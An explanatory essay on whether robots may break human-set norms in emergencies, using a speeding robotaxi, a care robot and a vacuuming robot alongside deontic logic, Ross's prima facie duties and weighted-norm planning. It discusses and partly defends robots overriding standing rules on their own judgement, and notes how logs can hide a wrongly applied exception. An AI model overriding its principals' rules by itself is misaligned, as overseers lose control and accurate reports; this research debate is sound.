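# Should robots be permitted to break human-given norms in emergencies?

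## What is a human-given norm, and what counts as breaking one in an emergency?

Robots that work among people follow rules that people have set. For example, a delivery robot keeps out of certain streets, a care robot asks before it gives anyone a drug, and a self-driving car obeys the traffic code. People usually want robots to follow these rules, but in an emergency, following one can lead to someone's death. The question is whether a robot should then be allowed to break the rule. Most work on this question is in machine ethics, which studies how to build machines that behave ethically, and in research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs, robots and people share one environment and its rules.

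*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A driverless taxi is carrying a passenger who is having a medical emergency, and it breaks the 50 km/h speed limit to reach its destination sooner.

The norm here is the speed limit, which a public authority set to make the road safer and which applies to everyone driving on it. If the taxi obeys the limit, the passenger waits longer for treatment, which may be harmless or fatal. If it speeds, a crash becomes more likely, which endangers the passenger and people outside the car who never agreed to that risk, and someone may have to pay a fine. The same paper describes a parallel case in which the taxi speeds on an empty, dry road in good visibility merely to arrive faster. The fine stands in that case, but the authorities are expected to cancel it in the emergency. Speeding is no safer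 in the emergency, so only the passenger's condition can justify it.

A milder version has already happened. In December 2025 a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025) reports that Waymo's support team noticed "unusual activity" in the car, called the rider and alerted 911, and that the taxi reached the hospital before the emergency services reached the taxi. 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025) adds that the car kept heading there while the staff made their calls. Riders can also call for help themselves. Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* describes a tablet in Waymo's cars that connects riders to its staff, and an emergency call button in the cars of its competitor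 Zoox. A person is supposed to be within reach on these services, and the case is harder when nobody answers in time.

### Norms, conflicts and emergencies

A norm is a rule that makes some conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation. An obligation requires something of the agent, a prohibition rules something out, and a permission leaves the agent free to do it. To violate a norm is to act contrary to one that applies, whether or not the act is justified. *Feats without Heroes* (2016), an article on robot ethics, offers a compact notation:

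C → {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

A norm can be written in the form "in a context C, it is (or is not) obligatory (O) or permitted (P) to perform an action α or to bring about a state σ." A taxi's speed limit then becomes "in this zone, it is not permitted to be travelling above 50 km/h." An obligation to bring about a state, rather than to perform a particular action, leaves the means open. A care robot obliged to keep a patient out of severe distress might use medicine or conversation, and a taxi might get its passenger to a doctor by driving faster or by meeting an ambulance halfway. Some apparent conflicts between norms disappear because the robot can meet its obligation by a permitted means.

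A human-given norm is a rule or standing instruction that a person or human institution has set for a robot. This is broader than some uses of "norm". *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), for example, separates norms from conventions and laws by how heavily a society punishes a breach. People scoff at someone who walks on the wrong side of a corridor, may shun someone who wears shoes in a Hindu temple, and write the gravest prohibitions into law. "Human-given norm" covers both the laws that apply to a robot's task and an owner's house rules. It excludes one-off commands such as "Take me to the hospital", but includes instructions such as "never exceed the limit", which stand until somebody withdraws them.

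Norms can collide. In 2014 Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, described a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It has an obligation to keep that person's pain as low as possible, and another to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The wireless connection is down, so the robot cannot reach the supervisor, and the drug would in fact be harmless. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the robot faces

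OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B)

that is, A is obligatory, B is obligatory, and doing both is physically impossible. Here A is giving the drug and B is withholding it. A normative conflict is any situation like this, in which two norms apply and the robot cannot keep both. Whatever the robot does when it can neither settle the conflict nor reach a human is its fallback. For the care robot that might mean withholding the drug and redialling.

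The taxi described so far is not quite in a normative conflict, because the speed limit is the only norm involved. The passenger's illness creates such a conflict only if someone has also given the taxi an obligation towards its passengers, such as an operator's instruction to get anyone in danger to medical help as fast as possible. It is convenient to assume that the operator has given this instruction, but the taxi could override the limit without it. To override a norm is to act against it because one judges that another consideration counts for more, and that consideration need not be a norm.

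An emergency is a situation in which serious harm is close and delay makes it more likely or worse. A passenger with a slow-growing tumour is not in an emergency, because a two-minute delay makes no difference to the harm. Nor is a passenger who is late for a flight, because although two minutes may matter a great deal, they face no serious harm. Whether a situation is an emergency depends on the facts, but a robot can judge only from the signs it detects.

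People also raise false alarms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote assistant cannot tell whether a rider is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital, and the unresponsive passenger is usually just asleep. People make these judgements through a camera and a loudspeaker, and a robot's own detection might be more or less accurate.

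### Norms and hard constraints

All of this assumes that the taxi can speed. Engineers can prevent that by capping its speed at 50 km/h in software, and then no reasoning about the passenger will make it go faster. A limit that removes the forbidden action from what the robot can do is a hard constraint, and specialists call the technique regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) explains that regimentation makes the bad behaviour impossible, whereas a sanction discourages it and leaves the agent its autonomy. The same words, "no faster than 50", can therefore be a norm for one taxi and a hard constraint for another.

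A standard objection to regimentation is that it makes no room for exceptional circumstances. *Governing Governance* (2017) raises this objection with the example of an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, which is almost exactly the taxi's predicament. Regimenting every action is also often difficult or impossible, as *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes, and Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues think that only small, controlled environments allow a set of constraints that fits every situation exactly. A hard constraint against touching people without their consent is difficult to build, unlike a speed cap, because the machine would first have to recognise consent.

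Neither point proves that the taxi ought to be able to speed. A city could accept both points and still prefer the speed cap, knowing that a passenger will occasionally arrive too late. In that case, the designers have settled the conflict in advance, without knowing the details of the particular emergency.

Designers can also give a robot firm prohibitions that stop short of hard constraints. Scheutz and Malle modified DIARC, their control software for robots, so that each task comes with a list of impermissible actions. When a plan contains one of these actions, the software first searches for a permitted alternative. If it finds none, it uses a moral reasoning component, if the robot has one, to decide whether to proceed anyway. The action stays on the list even if the robot performs it, so the prohibition still applies the next time, as a norm does.

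### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Talk of robots that disobey tends to run together several things that have little in common.

One is refusal, in which the robot declines a command and does nothing that a norm forbids. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give the example of a robot guide dog that refuses its blind owner's command to cross at a green light because a driver is running the red. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues count a nearly identical case as breaking a norm, because they start from the norm that the dog should obey its user. Both descriptions are coherent, since every refusal breaks a norm if obedience is one. It still seems better to treat refusal separately, because a speeding taxi does something that a rule exists to prevent, and a guide dog that stays on the kerb does not.

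A robot can also break a standing norm on its own judgement. In a scenario from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), a vacuuming robot under a norm against damaging itself finds broken glass in a room that a person keeps entering. It cannot warn the person, so it vacuums up the glass, even though doing so damages it. The speeding taxi is another example, if nobody told it to speed.

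The case changes if the human user, meaning the person who operates the robot or whom it serves, orders it to break a norm. In one example from Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, a passenger who needs to get to hospital asks the taxi for an illegal U-turn; the taxi declines, and the passenger forces it to turn. They think a user should be able to do this if the user understands that a violation will follow and accepts liability for it. Their scheme lets users overrule a refusal based on illegality but not one based on danger to other people. Speeding through a town, as in the running example, is both illegal and dangerous to other people, so it is unclear what the scheme implies there. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, raised a harder variant in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), asking whether a self-driving car should stop its drunk owner from taking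 the wheel when she urgently needs to get her child to hospital.

Finally, a robot may apply an exception, a kind of case that the norm's writers excluded from it. Sarathy and colleagues describe one from the law on intentional harms. Harmful contact with another person is normally battery, but a bystander who pushes a child out of the way of traffic is not liable, even if the child's arm breaks, because the law presumes consent when there is no time to obtain it. A robot that acted under an equivalent rule would not be breaking the norm. It would have to judge whether the case fits the exception, which is a narrower task than judging whether to override the rule. Similarly, people can give a robot standing permission to depart from a named norm under stated conditions.

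Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues use "norm exception" to mean a breach whose penalty the authorities waive afterwards. The term is misleading because, in their example of a speeding taxi, the speed limit still applied and the taxi broke it.

Violating a norm by mistake is different from choosing to break it. Har also reports that Waymo recalled software after Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo treated these violations as a defect, and nobody has suggested that the cars broke the rule for the sake of some greater good.

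The dispute about emergencies is mainly about robots that break a standing norm on their own judgement, like the taxi that speeds without being told to. This is the only case in which the robot puts its own assessment in place of a human one. When a user orders the robot to break the norm, a person has made the decision, and when an exception applies, people made it beforehand. If the robot refuses to break the norm, the refusal may be annoying or even harmful, but the robot has done nothing forbidden.

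### Asimov's ranking

The best-known attempt to settle such matters by rule is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) takes from his book *I, Robot* (1950). First, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first or second law. Preventing harm to humans therefore outranks obedience. On a quick reading, the taxi should speed, because the speed limit is an order and the passenger is in danger.

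The quick reading leaves out the other people on the road, whom speeding endangers. The first law covers harm to them as well as harm to the passenger, so both sides of the conflict sit at the top of the ranking, and the ranking gives no way to choose between them. It also doesn't specify whether a small chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as harm, or how sure the taxi must be that its passenger is really ill.

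Alvarez and colleagues, master's students and their supervisor at the University of Bergen, had to decide what the words of the first law meant before they could program it. Their simulated robot and human moved one tile at a time on a 15-by-15 grid with patches of lava. They defined "injure" as moving onto the human's tile, "allow to come to harm" as letting the human step onto lava, and "inaction" as making no attempt to prevent that step. The robot could see which way the human was facing but not where the human was going, so they also had to rate danger by distance from lava, counting six tiles as low and four or fewer as high.

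With these settings, the robot intercepted humans who were walking into lava. It also tried to stop a human whose route passed close to the lava without touching it. None of the three laws forbade this, because none mentions a person's freedom to go where they like. A tighter threshold would have led to fewer needless interventions but more late rescues. In a version with two humans in equal danger, the robot saved whichever one its program happened to consider last.

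This was a small student project, and it gives no error rates that would apply to a real street, but the words need defining whatever the size of the grid. The group concluded that "harm" is underspecified. If it means only bodily injury, a robot could satisfy the first law by never letting its owner leave the house. If it also includes lost autonomy or distress, what counts as harm begins to vary from person to person, and the laws lose the simplicity that made them attractive. Adding the second law would not help, because a robot that believed its owner was in danger would ignore an order to stand aside.

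More recent work has the same problem. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues start from what they call a quasi-Asimov priority, with safety first, human goals second and efficiency third. They then find that safety can mean the safety of the user, the surroundings or the machine, and that which should take priority depends on the context. Somebody still has to decide whose safety comes first for a particular passenger on a particular street, and this leaves open whether the robot may make that decision and, if not, who does.

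## Is overriding a norm the same as violating it?

When a taxi speeds to save its passenger, we can say either that it broke the speed limit for a good reason or that the limit did not bind it at that moment, so it broke nothing. Both descriptions can fit exactly the same drive, but only the first records a violation. The choice between them may also change what the taxi's operator owes other people afterwards.

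The first description has a short argument behind it:

1. In the emergency, the norm is in force and applies to what the robot is about to do.
2. To override the norm is to do what it forbids because something else counts for more.
3. To do what an applicable norm forbids is to violate it.
4. So every override is a violation, even when it is justified.

Steps 2 and 3 mostly spell out what the words mean, and are hard to deny if "violation" doesn't imply blame. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 1.

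Not every violation of a norm is an override. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses violated the traffic code, but nobody has suggested that they weighed it against anything, so they did not override it. Overriding a norm also doesn't make the violation a good one. A taxi that speeds on an empty road just to arrive sooner has put its passenger's convenience above the speed limit, and most people would say that was the wrong priority.

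According to Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, the philosopher Bernard Gert held that people may sometimes justifiably violate a moral rule, especially to uphold another one. He called a violation strongly justifiable if all impartial and reasonable people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues consider the violation by the taxi with the sick passenger strongly justifiable. This seems generous, because reasonable people could easily disagree about how much risk a driverless car may impose on pedestrians for one passenger's sake. But a weakly justifiable violation is still a violation, so the argument does not depend on this classification.

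### Does an emergency switch the norm off?

The main objection is to step 1. No council that sets a 50 km/h limit wants a passenger to die because a taxi kept to it. If asked about that case, the councillors might well have said they never meant the limit to cover it. On this view, a taxi that exceeds 50 km/h in an emergency does not violate the limit, properly understood.

Some norms already make exceptions for emergencies. The law on harmful contact, for example, excludes a bystander who pushes a child out of the way of traffic. A robot that acts in an excluded case is applying an exception rather than overriding the norm. Such cases don't refute the argument, which is only about overrides.

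The objection is more interesting when it appeals to unwritten exceptions. Suppose every norm has an implied exception for cases where something else matters more. Justified overrides are then impossible, because a norm does not apply whenever the robot has a good enough reason to act against it, and every violation is unjustified.

This is coherent, but it makes norms much less useful. Nobody can tell whether a norm with a silent clause applies without first doing the weighing that the norm was supposed to help with. A speed camera can establish that a taxi is doing 70 in a 50 zone without any information about the passenger's medical condition. If the robot does the weighing, its own judgement determines whether it has broken a rule, so a robot that weighs badly could sincerely report that it has never broken one.

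The objection also fits the speed limit less well than it fits some other rules. The limit exists to protect people near the road, and a sick passenger in a passing car does not make them any safer. The reason for driving at 50 still applies, so it seems more accurate to say that a stronger reason outweighs it than that it has disappeared.

### What survives a justified breach

The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross offered a way to keep step 1 without concluding that one must always obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the prima facie duty the most innovative element of his theory. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) explains that a prima facie duty always has some moral weight, but no such duty always has priority over the others. Examples include keeping promises and making amends for wrongs.

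In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but breaks the promise to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross thinks this is right, but that the promise still binds the person to some degree. The person should feel some compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the friend somehow.

If the speed limit works like the promise, it still counts while the taxi is breaking it. This would explain why the taxi should do 65 rather than 90 if 65 is enough, and why it should make up time on the empty bypass rather than outside the school. A limit that no longer applied would have no bearing on either choice.

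Ross was writing about people, however, and his theory does not fully apply to machines. He based a citizen's duty to obey the law on gratitude, fidelity and beneficence, and it would be odd to expect gratitude from a self-driving taxi. The company that runs the taxi benefits from public roads and can make promises about how its cars will behave, so it seems better to assign the company any duties that remain after a norm is overridden.

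Philosophers also dispute how much Ross's theory explains. Ross distinguished prima facie duties from "duty proper", which is what a person ought to do all things considered. The paper *More Right than Wrong* argues that he never made sense of the relation between the two, and that philosophers should drop duty proper and speak only of what we have most duty to do. This would make the taxi's case easier to describe. If duties differ only in degree, the taxi had less duty to respect the limit, and there is no separate final verdict that could cancel that duty.

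Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker, from *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), makes the leftover duties more concrete. A backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to stay warm until the storm passes. Most people would agree that she may do this and that she owes the owner for the damage. Feinberg explains this by saying that the owner's rights were in force all along and that she justifiably infringed them.

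Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), used "infringed" for any act contrary to a right, and "violated" only for those that are also wrong. In her terms, the hiker infringes the owner's rights without violating them, and a justified override would not be a violation either. This does not refute step 4, because "violation" in that argument means what Thomson called infringement. But two people who use the word differently can disagree about whether the taxi "violated" the limit while agreeing on every fact and moral judgement about the case.

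After a justified override, the taxi's operator plausibly still has some duties. It should report the override so that the council knows how often taxis override its limit. It should also repair any harm. If the taxi clips a parked car on the way to hospital, the car's owner should not have to pay for the damage. Often there will be nothing to repair, because the people the taxi endangered will never know about it. The taxi should obey the limit again as soon as the emergency ends, whether because it has reached the hospital or because the passenger turns out to have been asleep.

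These duties do not prove that a violation took place. A government that lawfully takes someone's land for a road pays the owner, and nobody concludes from the payment that it broke a rule. Similarly, a council could allow taxis to speed in emergencies on condition that their operators report each case and pay for any damage. The hiker's debt shows that the owner's interests still counted during the storm, but this is consistent with describing her act as falling under an exception that requires compensation.

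### Duties that begin with a violation

Deontic logic has a name for duties of this kind when they do depend on a violation. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only if someone has violated another obligation. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, describe the standard puzzle about them, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, but it works equally well with a taxi and a form for reporting speeding:

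1. The taxi ought not to speed.
2. It ought to be that if the taxi does not speed, it does not file a speeding report.
3. If the taxi speeds, it ought to file a speeding report.
4. The taxi speeds.

All four sentences can obviously be true together, and they seem to imply that the taxi ought to file a report. Write s for "the taxi speeds", r for "the taxi files a report" and O for "it ought to be that". A natural translation is then

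O¬s, O(¬s → ¬r), s → Or, s

Standard deontic logic derives O¬r from the first two formulas, so the taxi ought not to file a report. It also derives Or from the last two, so the taxi ought to file one. An axiom of the logic rules out having both, so the four sentences are inconsistent. Translating the third sentence as O(s → r) removes the contradiction, but that formula already follows from O¬s, so the third sentence becomes redundant.

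The trouble is that standard deontic logic divides situations into ideal ones and all the rest. Once the taxi speeds, it has left the ideal situations, and the logic has no way to express that speeding and reporting it is better than speeding and hiding it. Later logics rank situations instead. For the taxi the ranking, from best to worst, could be

¬s ∧ ¬r > ¬s ∧ r > s ∧ r > s ∧ ¬r

An obligation then takes the form O(B | A), meaning that B holds in the best situations where A holds. The best situations overall have no speeding, so O¬s is true. The best situations with speeding include a report, so O(r | s) is also true. The ban and the duty to report can therefore both hold, as Ross's view of the broken promise would require.

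Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that such a logic still needs a rule for deriving a plain obligation to report from O(r | s) and the fact that the taxi is speeding. If the logic adds that rule and also lets obligations combine in the way that produced O¬r, the contradiction returns. They also separate reparatory duties from other contrary-to-duty obligations, because a logic of repair has to represent time. Paying for a damaged car comes after the speeding, while speeding by no more than necessary happens during it. The second duty resembles a well-known example by James Forrester, in which one ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently.

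### Cancelled or overshadowed

In these examples, somebody violates an obligation. Another obligation can also override it, and van der Torre and Tan (1995) argue in *Cancelling and overshadowing* that logicians should distinguish the two cases. They hold that a violation overshadows an obligation, whereas another conditional obligation can cancel it.

Van der Torre explains the difference in his doctoral thesis. An overshadowed obligation is still in force, although there is no longer any point in trying to act on it. After a robbery, for example, it is too late to prevent the crime, but it still ought not to have happened. A cancelled obligation no longer applies, much as "birds fly" does not apply to penguins, and nobody thinks a penguin is failing to do something it should. For example, the rule of etiquette against eating with your fingers is cancelled for asparagus by a more specific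 rule that you should eat it with your fingers.

In this work, obligations of the cancelled kind are "overridden", and acting against them is often not a violation. That seems to contradict step 4 directly, though much of the disagreement is about the word "overridden". Here it means that one rule displaces another, whereas the argument above is about an agent that acts against a norm that still applies.

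The thesis also accommodates Ross's view. It divides overriding into a strong form, where a more specific obligation cancels a general one, and a weak form, which covers conflicts between prima facie duties. Its example of the weak form is breaking a promise to prevent a disaster. The need to prevent the disaster cancels the promise as an actual obligation, but only overshadows it as a prima facie one. So whether the taxi violates the norm it overrides could depend on whether one means an actual or a prima facie obligation.

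A useful test is whether the reason for the rule still applies. Eating asparagus by hand offends nobody at a table where that is the custom, so the reason for the general rule against eating with your hands no longer applies. Speeding past a crossing still endangers pedestrians in an emergency, so it looks much more like the broken promise.

### Two ways to write the speed limit

A programmer could give the taxi its norms in either form. Let s mean that the taxi exceeds 50 km/h, e that the passenger is in an emergency, and h that the taxi gets the passenger to hospital as fast as it safely can. Suppose that it cannot do h without s, and that the operator has told it to do h in an emergency. The first version has a general ban and a stronger duty:

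O¬s
O(h | e), which takes priority over O¬s

The second version writes the emergency into the ban, which then means "do not exceed 50 unless the passenger is in an emergency":

O(¬s | ¬e)
O(h | e)

| Situation | What the taxi does | General ban and stronger duty | Ban with "unless" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency | Keeps to 50 | No violation | No violation |
| No emergency | Speeds | Violates the limit | Violates the limit |
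| Emergency | Speeds to hospital | Violates the limit, with a justification | No violation |
| Emergency | Keeps to 50 | Violates the hospital duty | Violates the hospital duty |

A taxi that follows either version keeps to 50 on ordinary trips and speeds in an emergency, so an observer could not tell from its driving which version it follows. In the table, the versions differ only in the third row, and only in what counts as a violation.

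The two approaches can produce different behaviour in unusual cases. Suppose that a flood has closed every road to the hospital. If the general ban gives way only while the stronger duty can apply, the taxi must obey the speed limit again. The "unless" clause, as written, still lets the taxi speed around town to no purpose for as long as the passenger is ill. The drafters could fix this by writing "unless speeding would help a passenger in an emergency", but they would have to anticipate the problem.

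False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose the taxi mistakenly classifies a sleeping passenger as unconscious and speeds. There is no emergency, so it has violated the limit under both versions. But if the taxi logs only what it classifies as violations, the first version produces an entry that gives the unconscious passenger as the justification, and somebody can ask the passenger about it. The second version produces no entry, so the log omits a real violation.

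The word "unless" can also mislead, because it can introduce either an exception to a rule or a violation of one. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan study obligations with an "unless" clause. In one example, someone should buy apples or pears and should not buy apples. She should therefore buy pears, unless she buys apples. Buying apples ends her duty to buy pears, but only because she has broken a rule. They warn that this is fundamentally different from an exceptional circumstance, so whoever writes an "unless" clause for a robot needs to make clear which of the two it describes.

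Even in the first version, the logic may not count a violation. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), Parent lets one obligation override another on three conditions. It must be impossible to fulfil both, the overriding obligation must cover a more specific situation, and someone in that situation must be able to keep the general one. The hospital duty qualifies, since a taxi with a sick passenger can still keep to the speed limit. A rule for taxis that are already speeding fails the third condition, because such a taxi cannot also be keeping to the limit. It is therefore a contrary-to-duty rule, and the violation stands. When a more specific obligation overrides the general one and the agent complies with it, Parent does not count the general one as violated, so the emergency taxi commits no violation in either version.

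This is clearly the right result for Parent's main example, the asparagus, but it is less convincing for the taxi, because the danger to pedestrians remains. He does recognize the problem with losing track of a norm altogether. In some earlier systems the general obligation disappears once it has an exception, which he and others call the drowning effect, and then nobody can check whether people have complied with it. His own system avoids this by ranking situations twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are. Tan and van der Torre (1995), in *DefDiode*, had proposed similar separate rankings three decades earlier, one for violations and one for exceptions. The two rankings can differ, since an emergency is abnormal without being anyone's violation, while a taxi that speeds to save two minutes may be perfectly normal and still be violating the limit.

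### Sorting violations after the event

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues are interested in the institution that discovers a violation and has to respond. They define disobedience as intentional norm violation, so even a justified override counts as a violation, and they distinguish four types of disobedience.

In direct disobedience, the agent expects nobody to notice or thinks that breaking the norm is worth the penalty. One example is the taxi in a hurry. Another is a house robot that goes off to charge its low battery when its owner wants a third beer, and the owner may be too drunk to notice. In a norm exception, such as the emergency taxi, the agent has a justification, expects no penalty and does not mind who sees it. Civil disobedience is public and aims to change the norm. For example, activists promoting cancer checks and breastfeeding post images of breasts on a platform that prohibits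 such images, and accept that they will be banned. The last type is the troll, such as a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know that he can afford the fines.

The institution responds differently to each type of norm-breaking. It penalises direct disobedience and audits its own monitoring. It waives the penalty for a justified exception. It penalises civil disobedience but records the protest as a possible reason to reform the norm. It also penalises trolls, but gives them no say in reform.

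The paper proposes an architecture with separate stages for monitoring, assessment and response. The monitor establishes which norms applied and which of them the agent broke. A separate enforcement policy determines what happens to violators, so the institution can forgive a violation and still record it. Forgiven violations are given the status "breached_waived". A violation qualifies only if the policy permits a waiver and the agent offered a justification that is relevant, fits the agent's account of events and does not conflict with reliable evidence.

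The monitor handles the two versions of the speed limit differently. With the general ban, it finds a breach, someone checks whether the passenger was sick, and the case ends as "breached_waived". With the "unless" clause, the monitor treats the emergency as one of the facts that determine which norms apply, so it finds no breach and closes the case as "compliant". The system still has a record, because it opens a case for every event it observes. But it examines justifications only after finding a breach, so nobody checks whether the passenger was sick unless later evidence reopens the case.

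The paper is not entirely consistent about whether overriding a norm violates it. In its summary of the four types, the agent with a justified exception expects "no detachment", which means that the norm produced no obligation in this case. This is the objection to step 1. But the architecture can grant a waiver only if there was an obligation and the agent broke it. Perhaps the agent expects to have had no obligation and the institution finds that it had one and broke it, but the paper does not spell this out.

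It is also unclear how to classify an honest mistake. Suppose a taxi speeds to a hospital because it mistakes a sleeping passenger for one who needs emergency care. Once the hospital finds nothing wrong with him, the justification fails, and the case falls into the default category of direct disobedience, along with the taxi that sped to save time. The institution could treat the mistake as an excuse, but the paper reserves excuses for unintentional violations, and this taxi sped on purpose.

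Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues did not build a working version, because they thought a toy system in a narrow domain would teach them no more than analysis did. They assume for now that the institution makes no errors, and they leave appeals to future work. So nobody knows how often such a system would confuse one type with another, and the sorting depends partly on the agent's own account of its reasons.

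### Who wrote the exception, and who reads the log

Under the definitions used here, overriding a norm means violating it. The taxi can behave the same way whether it overrides the speed limit or follows an exception to it, and the practical difference lies partly in who wrote the exception. Suppose the council's limit has no emergency clause, but the operator adds one to the taxi's software. After an emergency trip, the taxi's log will record compliance, while the council's camera will correctly record a violation, because an operator cannot create an exception to somebody else's norm by editing its own copy. The council could, however, give the operator standing permission to speed under stated conditions. If the taxi itself infers that the council would have wanted an exception, it has still overridden the limit.

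The other difference is whether anyone reviews the act. A council that prefers an "unless" clause can still require a log entry every time a taxi exceeds 50, whatever the reason. A clause that lets a care robot give a painkiller when it cannot reach its supervisor can carry the same requirement. Logging everything has drawbacks, since the entries would include passengers' medical emergencies and somebody would have to read them. Both versions also leave the robot able to take the forbidden action, and logging does nothing about that danger. But it would remove the worst feature of the "unless" clause, which is that there is no record when a robot wrongly applies the exception.

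Even with full logs, the wording could affect who has the burden of proof. Under a general ban, the operator has to show that there was an emergency, whereas under an "unless" clause the council may have to show that there was not, using evidence that the operator's own sensors collected. Until someone measures how well these machines recognise emergencies, it seems better to leave the burden with the operator.

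## How would a robot work out that a norm should give way?

A taxi that can exceed 50 km/h still needs a way to tell when it should. In the simplest proposal, people give each norm a number for its importance, and the robot uses these numbers to look for the behaviour that violates the norms least. Other researchers would give the robot the purposes its norms serve, or train it by trial and error. In all of these approaches, the robot reasons from what people supply, and a bad choice of what to supply can do more harm than a flaw in the algorithm.

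### Putting weights on norms

Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz develop the numerical approach in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, the paper with the vacuuming robot and the broken glass. They need a way to describe an uncertain world and state norms about it.

They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the robot in each state, and the probability of each state that might follow each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there. For the taxi, a state might record the car's position, its speed and the passenger's condition. Accelerating would very probably lead to a higher speed, with a small chance of a collision. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

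They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ is true at every step from now on, F φ that it is true at some later step, X φ that it is true at the next step, and φ U ψ that φ stays true until ψ is. A speed limit becomes G ¬speeding. The vacuuming robot has four norms:

| Norm | Core of the formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
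| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | ¬talk U ¬talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

Earlier researchers had already combined formulas with decision processes. Software can turn a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the sequence of states and tracks whether it satisfies the formula. A planner that runs the automaton alongside the decision process can compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. If there are several norms, the planner can join their formulas with "and" and maximise the probability of keeping them all.

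This approach fails when the robot cannot keep all the norms. The highest achievable probability is then zero, every policy achieves it, and the planner has no basis for choosing between policies. This situation is common. Even if cleaning were its only norm, the vacuuming robot could not keep it, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. A taxi that speeds for one minute has permanently broken G ¬speeding, so slowing down again would not raise the probability above zero.

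Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms at a price. At each time step it chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, so that whatever happens in that step does not count against the norm, but the robot pays the norm's weight w. The total cost for a norm is

Σ γᵗ w, summed over the steps t at which the robot suspends it

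Here γ is a discount factor, set at 0.99. It makes later suspensions count slightly less and keeps the total finite, since suspending a norm for ever adds w/(1 − γ), or 100w, to the total. The robot then follows the policy with the lowest expected total.

In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so it waits. In the broken-glass case, the penalty for vacuuming is again 200, but the penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 5,001 because there is a one-in-eight chance that the person walks in, so the robot vacuums. In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. The expected penalty is 3.96 for interrupting the call and 100 for then leaving the glass there permanently. The total of 103.96 is less than 200,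 so the robot warns the person and leaves the glass.

The last result depends on the discount factor, which Kasenberg and Scheutz use to keep the sums finite. If γ were 0.995, the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever would be 200 instead of 100. With the interruption, the total would be about 204, and the robot ought to vacuum up the glass even though this would damage it. They concede that it is debatable whether to discount the wrongness of future violations at all.

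The method requires people to write the formulas, choose the weights and supply every transition probability. Its computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, and a traffic code has far more norms than the four in the two-room example.

### The taxi in numbers

The same approach works for the taxi, with some invented numbers. Suppose that the hospital is 10 km away, so the trip takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and 7.5 minutes at 80, and that each extra minute adds one percentage point to the passenger's risk of death. Speeding saves 4.5 minutes and so reduces that risk by 0.045. Let a death weigh W and each minute of speeding w, and ignore discounting, which makes little difference over such a short trip. Speeding wins when

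0.045W > 7.5w

which means when W/w is greater than about 167. This is a low bar. A ratio of 167 implies that a death is only as bad as one car speeding for two hours and 47 minutes, and most people would presumably think it much worse than that.

But the taxi might be wrong about the passenger. If the probability of a real emergency is p, the expected benefit of speeding falls to 0.045pW while the weight against it stays the same, so W/w has to exceed 167/p. That threshold is 333 if p is 50% and 1,667 if p is 10%. The choice of ratio therefore also determines how likely an emergency must be before the taxi speeds. Kasenberg and Scheutz's ratio of 40,000 to 1 was for an injured person and a dirty floor. With the same ratio between a death and a minute of speeding, a taxi would speed whenever it put the chance of an emergency above about 0.4%, so it would probably speed for many passengers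 who were only asleep.

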